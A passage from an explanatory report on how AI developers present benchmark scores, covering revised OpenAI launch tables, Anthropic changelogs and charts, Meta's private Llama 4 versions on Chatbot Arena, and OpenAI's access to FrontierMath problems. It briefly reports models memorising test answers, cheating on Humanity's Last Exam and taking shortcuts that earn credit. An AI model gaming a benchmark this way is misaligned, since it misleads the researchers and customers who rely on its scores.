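Several of the temporary numbers favoured Astra, and they were showing when most readers could first open the post. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath grew from about 10 points to 20, and its hallucination rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. But a higher ExploitBench score for Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two changes raised Anthropic's HealthBench scores. Those two were the only changes in the table that lasted. Forlini also found a lasting rise in one of Astra's coding scores, from 57.7% to 57.9%.

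The FrontierMath changes look large partly because the test is small. Nearly all the published scores would fit a set of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 points. A fall from 87.8% to 78% would then mean 32 correct answers instead of 36, which could come from a different run or effort level. In a Chinese version of the post, OpenAI gave Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, which would be one more correct answer than the 87.8% in the English version.

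OpenAI gave two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%. In a footnote to the later version of the table, it called the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-step limit, which customers wouldn't face, and said that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The table still lists 5.5%. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times that score, but only about 3.4 times 11.5%.

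Before the launch, OpenAI changed which run it reported for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The draft it sent to journalists gave the maximum-effort score, 98.6%, but the launch table gave the slightly better score from high effort.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates. Different research teams produce the scores and send them to a central team. OpenAI blamed the withdrawal of the first version on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and later said it had an unrelated reason that it couldn't disclose.

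Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They said a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing, a practice known as benchmaxxing. They also criticized Astra's system card for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test and leaving out even the number of questions.

The number of questions matters because rates vary more by chance on a small test. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, so a fall to 2% could easily be chance. But with 2,000 questions the standard error is under half a point, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. Both models' rates fell by 2 to 3 points and then returned exactly to their old values, which suggests that OpenAI switched between two versions of the test or its grading, though it hasn't confirmed this.

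Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates. A score depends on the model version, its time and computing budget, the harness and the grading, and he said all of these are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI did this only in part, in an undated footnote about ExploitBench, and the page has no list of revisions.

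Chen's account and the edits that worked against Astra both give less reason to suspect deliberate manipulation. But without a record of changes, readers can't tell whether an edit corrected an error or substituted a better-looking run.

### Averages and dated corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic's usual practice makes its scores less dependent on lucky runs. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic averaged its results over five independent trials at fixed settings, with two stated exceptions. Both exceptions raised the model's score, from 80.6% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, and from 57.8% to 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic published the lower scores in the system card. It also marked three further results there as coming from a non-standard setting, which the launch post hadn't mentioned.

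The Terminal-Bench exception affected the ranking. The best OpenAI model in the comparison scored 58.1%, so Opus 4.5 was ahead with the larger reasoning budget and behind with the smaller one. Anthropic's two results differ by 1.5 points, with standard errors of 1.34 and 1.05 points, so the larger budget may not have helped at all.

The comparison with rivals' scores may also be unfair. Anthropic found that some Terminal-Bench failures came from a shortage of computer memory, so it doubled the resources for every model it ran. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 54.2% to 56.7% and GPT-5.1's from 47.6% to 48.6%. Anthropic gave the higher scores in a footnote to the launch post, but the system card's summary table still lists the lower ones beside an Opus 4.5 score that benefited from the extra resources.

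Anthropic's system cards often begin with a dated changelog, and some entries correct serious errors. On 24 November 2025, the company admitted it had misdescribed how Opus 4.5 trained on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with public training tasks and public test tasks. The model had trained on a reshuffled mixture of both groups, not only on the public training tasks as Anthropic had originally said.

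The original chart showed scores on the public test set, so the model may have seen some of those tasks during training. Anthropic replaced it with the ARC Prize Foundation's scores on the semi-private set, which the model wasn't trained on. Readers of the first version would have had no reason to suspect contamination, but they can find out what was wrong from the changelog.

Other corrections were tiny. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating. It also lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after the same kind of check. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected a statement in the Claude Fable 5 system card about Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The model had done best at high effort, not at maximum. A changelog covers only the errors a company finds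 and chooses to report, but it lets outsiders see which number replaced which, and when.

### Charts that mislead

Charts can exaggerate a difference even when every number in them is correct. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* accused Anthropic of a "chart crime" for cutting off the vertical axis of a graph in the announcement, and redrew the graph with a continuous axis. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and the best OpenAI model 77.9%. Opus 4.5's bar would be 4% taller than OpenAI's on an axis that starts at zero, and 38% taller on one that starts at 70%. A 3-point lead on the benchmark's 500 tasks is also small enough that chance could explain it.

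A graph's scale can also make a developer's results look worse than they are. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, a chart of its FrontierCode results showed the score falling at higher effort. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, thought the scale exaggerated the drop. The score did fall, because the model made more unrequested changes at higher effort. thezvi also found it odd that Anthropic had highlighted particular tests by Artificial Analysis, since Opus 5 did not come first on some of the others. The selection hid some weaknesses but did not misrepresent the model's overall rank, because Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time.

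A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had replaced a chart of BrowseComp scores against cost in its launch post for Claude Sonnet 5. In an edit dated 30 June, Anthropic (2026) explained that the original data came from a simpler method than the one it normally uses for web-research tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) reports that the corrected results put Sonnet 5 roughly level with the more expensive Opus 4.8.

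The software developer Schmalbach objected in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the first chart had shown Sonnet 5 behind Opus 4.8 and ended at a cost of about $10, while the new one extended to $50. Schmalbach called the replacement tampering, which seems too strong for a change that Anthropic dated and explained. Schmalbach accepted that the new method might be better but wanted Anthropic to publish both charts, the data behind them and a full account of the differences. This is a good proposal, because a model that needs five times the budget to match another is a different product from one that matches it at the same price.

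### Benchmarks that disappear between releases

A developer can also make its results look better by leaving out a benchmark that it used last time. Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 system cards less than three months apart. The older card had sections on SWE-bench Pro, SpreadsheetBench, BrowseComp-Plus and MMMU, but the newer one did not. Anthropic replaced BrowseComp-Plus with the original BrowseComp, and MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, with a variant called MMMU-Pro. It added tests of long documents, finance and finding the causes of software failures.

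The other two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SpreadsheetBench, had no obvious replacement. Saturation is an unlikely reason for dropping them, since Opus 4.5 had scored only 52.0% on the first and 64.3% on the second. Anthropic kept AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, although Opus 4.5 had already scored 100% on it with programming tools and Anthropic had found signs that the model had memorized answers.

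The omissions don't show that Opus 4.6 did badly on the two dropped benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on a few other evaluations, so it wasn't hiding every decline. It may have dropped the two benchmarks because of cost, technical faults or a change of priorities. The two system cards don't contain enough information to distinguish those reasons from a disappointing result. To find out whether the scores fell, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 on both benchmarks under the settings that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5.

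## Testing many versions in private: Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A developer can choose among versions of a model as well as among runs and benchmarks. On 5 April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, but the score came from a version it didn't release. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch.

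### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of several universities, including the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. There is no answer key, so the votes show which answers people prefer, not necessarily which are correct. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that people were using Chatbot Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

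A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating players' strength from the results of their matches. It finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

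Suppose A has a rating of 1417 and B has 1317. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. With a 10-point lead, it would be 51.4%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating of 1417 can't be interpreted without the other models' ratings.

After n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Two models with 3,000 votes each have to be nearly 18 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap.

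### A score from an unreleased model

Llama 4 Maverick was the larger of the two models that Meta released on 5 April. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and, in the same sentence, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is an older rating system that Arena used at first.) The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

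People who tried the released model soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's paired comparisons, which it calls battles, and added the released version to the leaderboard.

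Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. Customers couldn't get the version whose score Meta had advertised. Meta had labelled the advertised version experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions. But readers of the launch post couldn't tell how much the customization had affected the score.

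At the same time, an online user who claimed to have resigned from Meta in protest made a more serious accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. He attributed the uneven quality that users saw to software that still needed stabilizing. His denial did not cover the separate complaint about the experimental version, which Meta had already acknowledged using.

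Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a startup, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) counts this as an admission of manipulation. His account is strong evidence that Meta picked versions to suit particular tests, perhaps beyond Arena, but it doesn't support the claim that Meta trained on test sets.

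When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, Fortune (2026) called the published scores competitive with the leading models, provided independent experts could confirm them, and reminded readers of the Llama 4 episode. Fortune (2026) repeated the accusations about Llama 4 in July, in its coverage of Muse Spark 1.1.

### Counting the private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model less often than others. They disclosed this in the paper.

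Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to find them on the site. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so the study did not affect the ratings. On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer named Meta in its conference abstract, but added that the one model then made public had taken second place.

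The count of 27 is an estimate, because a model's replies about its origin can be wrong. Seven of the 27, codenamed unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave one to four usable replies each. Those replies identified the models as Llama but didn't name Meta as the trainer, so another company could have built them on Llama. Even without those seven, Meta would have had twice as many models as Google.

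Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large labs test more because they build more. It also said it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It denied having an "unstated policy", noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. The evidence shows that labs used private testing very unequally, but not whether Arena intended this.

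### How much choosing the best version adds

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests several versions and publishes only the one with the highest rating. Testing 20 versions instead of one raised the published rating by about 50 points. They had originally estimated the possible gain at about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the original simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model and that its result depended entirely on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. When Arena simulated 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

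These results differ mainly because a version can win through lucky votes or because voters really prefer its answers. The scores of identical versions differ only by luck. For 50 identical versions, Singh and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact average gain is about 14 points for the best of 50, close to Arena's 11, and about 13 for the best of 27.

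Real differences between versions raise the top score further. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the paper's examples. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average version, and about 43 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair answer when the developer releases the winner, but if it releases a different version, as Meta did, the published rating describes a model nobody can use. In either case, a company that submits one version has to compete with the best of another company's 27.

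The researchers also tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the scores were consistent with equal ability because their confidence intervals, each roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. This is true, but a developer that could publish only the 1069 would still gain four places by luck.

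Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the published intervals are the usual 95% ones, the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the second version. The experiment shows that choosing between versions can change a model's rank, but it included only two pairs of models, too few for a reliable estimate of the usual gain.

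Arena also argued in its defence that any benefit from luck soon disappears, because it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. New votes do correct the rating over time, but the developer's launch post still shows the rating at its highest.

### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Private testing also gives developers data. When a company runs its own model for Arena, it receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but often with restrictions on use, had together received 29.7%, and the developers of 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

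Arena objected that open models had taken part in 40.9% of battles and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, and OpenAI's and Google's large shares don't depend on how the other models are classified.

Part of the inequality comes from how often Arena shows each model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then new, appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers collected on 28 February 2025, while no model from the nonprofit lab Allen AI appeared in more than 3.4% of the battles collected on any day. These are the highest values from small daily samples, so they exaggerate the typical difference, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. That's a reasonable aim, but showing those models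 more often also gives the leading companies more data about what voters ask.

Arena had also largely stopped showing many older models. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models were almost inactive in March and April 2025, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The almost inactive models made up 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. Arena's prompts have changed a lot, with Russian rising from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. Singh and colleagues didn't measure how much retiring models had affected the real leaderboard.

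### Training on Arena data

The researchers tested how much the Arena data helps by training three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training the same and varied only the share of examples from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

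| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If human voters had the same preferences as GPT-4o, that would equal about 200 points on Arena under the rating formula. Arena replied that the result isn't reliable evidence about the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts, so the size of the gain on the real leaderboard is unknown.

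Some gain is likely, partly because the prompts repeat. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, about a fifth in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

MMLU tests academic knowledge, and a model could become much better at answering ordinary users' questions without learning more facts. The researchers therefore went too far when they took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had learned to do well on Arena without improving in general. A different set of conversations, with human judges, would have been a better control.

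### What Arena permits in 2026

LMArena still lets developers test unreleased models in private. Under a policy it revised after the dispute, LMArena gives the model an anonymous label and collects votes until the rating is stable or the developer withdraws the model. It then sends the developer the rating with up to 20% of the votes, and removes the model from the site. The policy now explicitly allows developers to test several versions at once.

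Arena's rules on publishing a score are much stricter than in April 2025. Under its policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a score before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena marks the score as preliminary until the public release, and also removes the model if the developer misses a two-week deadline for that release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that developers using this kind of early access must publicly announce their commitment to release the model.

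These rules address what Meta did with Maverick, but they don't stop a developer from testing 27 versions and releasing the best one. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each developer to perhaps three at a time. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned instead to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes. The extra votes deal with luck in the voting, but readers still don't see the scores of the versions that the developer discarded.

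Labs now use the private tests to develop products as well as to get a public ranking. LMArena says that testing models under codenames helps companies decide what to release. Sacra's investor-research note *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* reports that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests, and that some of the labs it ranks also pay it for private evaluations. Sacra considers even the appearance of bias a risk to Arena's business, because buyers have to believe that nobody can pay for a better rank.

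## A developer that paid for the test: OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark in December 2024, it already had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was involved.

### Hard problems with checkable answers

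Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explained in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians had helped create hundreds of new problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The problems were unpublished, so they shouldn't have been in models' training data. Each has a definite answer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, that a program can check. One sample problem requires finding a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Reviewers checked that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics.

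Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the standard test, in which a model can reason at length and run Python programs before it submits an answer. A program checks the answer but not the reasoning, so a model gets full credit even if it takes a shortcut. For example, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

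Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, added in 2025, is research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it tested six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

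### A record score and a late disclosure

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Some readers suspected that o3 had solved mainly the easiest problems, since about a quarter of the benchmark was at the level of school mathematics olympiads. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers that existed then. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* includes his estimate that about 40% of the problems models had solved were from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3.

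On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI added a sentence to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI had the problems. In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch AI had told them not to email problems or write them in online editors. The contractor believed that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the test.

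Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized in a reply to the post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding and its access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. According to Epoch AI's later *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the partnership before the November launch, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work. OpenAI was responsible for the public secrecy, but Epoch AI could have told every contributor this most important fact from the start.

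Under the contract, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

Besiroglu's reply also mentioned a held-back set that OpenAI had never seen, which would let Epoch AI check models independently. But Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for the 25% until it had run its own test, though he personally believed the score. The finished set contained 53 problems, and OpenAI received the questions but not the solutions.

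### About 10% for the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it within days. The model scored about 10%, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. A gap of 15 points is too large to be due to chance on sets of this size, where the standard error of the difference is less than 4 points.

OpenAI had changed the model since December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was a different model from the preview the foundation had tested. Gülen (2025) writes in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed".

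OpenAI may also have used more computation or a better harness in December. On an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, the preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit. Glazer pointed out in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's o3 announcement had included two FrontierMath scores, one of at least 25% and one of at most 10%. Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI had produced the higher score, but was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the model. The lower score is close to what Epoch AI measured in April.

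OpenAI and Epoch AI probably also used different problems. OpenAI may have tested o3 on an early set of 180, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. This difference can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the early set means about 45 correct answers. Epoch AI had made only ten problems public, so at least 35 of those 45 should also be in the later set. A model that solved only those 35 would still score 12%.

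The April result therefore means that customers couldn't buy the system that achieved OpenAI's December score, not that OpenAI invented the score. Similarly, Meta's customers couldn't use the version of Maverick that ranked second on Chatbot Arena.

### Did OpenAI train on the problems?

For *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3, but had received no answer by publication. Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch AI to get the verbal agreement in writing. One contributor to FrontierMath doubted that this would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement and developers often train on test data without noticing.

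The held-back problems allow a better check, because a model that has memorized the solutions OpenAI has should do much worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks. Epoch AI published this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro on the first version of the benchmark.

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held back | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-back problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
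| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 (solutions only) | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 20 (questions and solutions) | 25% | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points lower on the held-back problems than on the others, as would be expected if it had memorized some of the others. But these tiers had only 53 held-back problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 points. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no advantage to a large one.

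In Tier 4, where OpenAI didn't even have the held-back questions, the model scored 30 points higher on them than on the others. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant, and an exact test gives about a 7% probability of a Tier 4 gap this large by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, five of them among the 20 held back.

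These results are moderate evidence against memorization in OpenAI's later models, but they don't cover o3. The closest evidence on o3 is Glazer's description of a high-scoring run by the smaller o3-mini. The model's reasoning was extremely long, and it caught many of its own mistakes, which would be odd if it were recalling stored answers.

### Did OpenAI use the problems to guide development?

A developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Suppose that OpenAI tried twenty training methods, tested each resulting model on FrontierMath and kept the method that scored best. No problem would enter the training data, but the final score would result from selecting for performance on FrontierMath. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* raises the possibility of a more specific use, in which a developer checks a verifier (a second model that evaluates steps of reasoning)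 against the benchmark.

The held-back problems can't reveal this kind of use. They come from the same project and test the same skills, so a method chosen for doing well on the other problems should do well on these too. Scores on unrelated mathematics are better evidence, and OpenAI's models have since solved open problems that weren't in any benchmark.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible for o3 because the set of 180 problems dates from 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the statement, and it doesn't cover later models, which OpenAI developed after having the problems for much longer.

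People also disagreed about how much such access is worth. One commenter argued that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar private set with little delay. Another roughly estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is not much for OpenAI. But a private set wouldn't have given OpenAI the same advantage in published comparisons, because those would still have used problems that neither OpenAI nor its rivals had practised on. Only OpenAI could measure its progress on FrontierMath, the test that everyone reports, whenever it liked.

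Some contributors also cared about this because they thought they were helping the world notice dangerous capabilities, and didn't want to help a company reach them sooner. One mathematician guessed that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI, and drafted an email to withdraw, but never sent it. The mathematician later thought that staying had been the right decision.

### Did the money influence what Epoch AI published?

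The contract clearly affected what Epoch AI disclosed. For six weeks after the launch, readers could not know that a company whose models were on the chart had paid for the test. OpenAI controlled when they could find out, and they did so on the day it announced its record.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI influenced the scores. Epoch AI published the 10% result for o3, which embarrassed OpenAI, its funder, as well as comparisons that could have exposed cheating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded Epoch AI's evaluation work, according to a March 2025 Epoch AI post copied by Lightnews.

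Epoch AI also changed what it tells contributors. On the website for a symposium where mathematicians wrote Tier 4 problems, it said that OpenAI was paying and would have access to everything except a held-back set.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Errors in the first version of FrontierMath affected its scores more than the funding did. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected second version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

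Earlier corrections give an idea of what was wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its checking program had marked correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong, including GPT-5.2 Pro's. Another Tier 4 problem had a mistake in the question. So did a public problem, which several models had answered correctly as printed.

Such errors lower the maximum possible score. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If the errors had made correct answers fail on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. Scores on the original and corrected versions therefore aren't comparable, and part of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 to later models' scores comes from the corrections.

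A faulty answer key can also expose memorization. A model that had learned OpenAI's copy of the solutions would have repeated the wrong answers and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. Instead, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. This is only weak evidence about any one model, because points gained on some problems could outweigh points lost on others.

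### GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4. That version has 43 problems, two of them public. The score is consistent with 40 correct answers on the other 41.

OpenAI didn't say who ran the test. OpenAI had only 28 of the private Tier 4 problems in the first version, and a single mistake on a set that small lowers the score by at least 3.6 points. Unless OpenAI has since received more problems or averaged several runs, Astra's score must include problems that Epoch AI held back, so Epoch AI probably ran at least part of the test.

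Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a separate score for Astra on the held-back problems, but its total score implies a minimum. Even if all seven problems removed from Tier 4 were held-back ones, 13 of the original 20 would remain. Astra made only one mistake in the whole set, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13, or 92%. If the old division of problems still applies, memorizing OpenAI's copies can't explain that result. A model can also do well without special access, as Claude Fable 5.1 did with a score of 87.8%.

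OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, though Epoch AI's page on the second version doesn't give the new numbers. Anyone can read the 12 public problems. Other developers aren't given the rest to study, but their servers receive the questions during testing, as with ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. To reduce the risk of exposing the questions, Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another provider's servers.

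### Other tests with commercial ties

A developer can pay for a test of its model without owning the problems. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 on FrontierMath. Epoch AI did not sign a confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, partly because network faults affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch AI disclosed the payment and the faults alongside the score.

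Humanity's Last Exam, the set of academic questions on which Astra trailed the Claude models, is indirectly tied to Meta. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, created it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety when Alexandr Wang was Scale's chief executive. Wang now leads AI at Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. This conflict of interest is milder than OpenAI's because most of the exam's questions are public, so Meta's rivals can study them too.

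*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for held-back tests run outside the leading labs, and names Epoch AI among the organizations that already do some of this work. Epoch AI now sells access to the programs that check solutions for a newer benchmark made of unsolved problems. On its page for that benchmark, *FrontierMath*, it commits to giving access on uniform terms and to no company exclusively.

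## When a benchmark stops measuring: SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and developers routinely cited it when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI published evidence that many of the benchmark's tests rejected correct answers and that models had seen some of the answers in training. Whereas Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

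### From a bug report to a verdict

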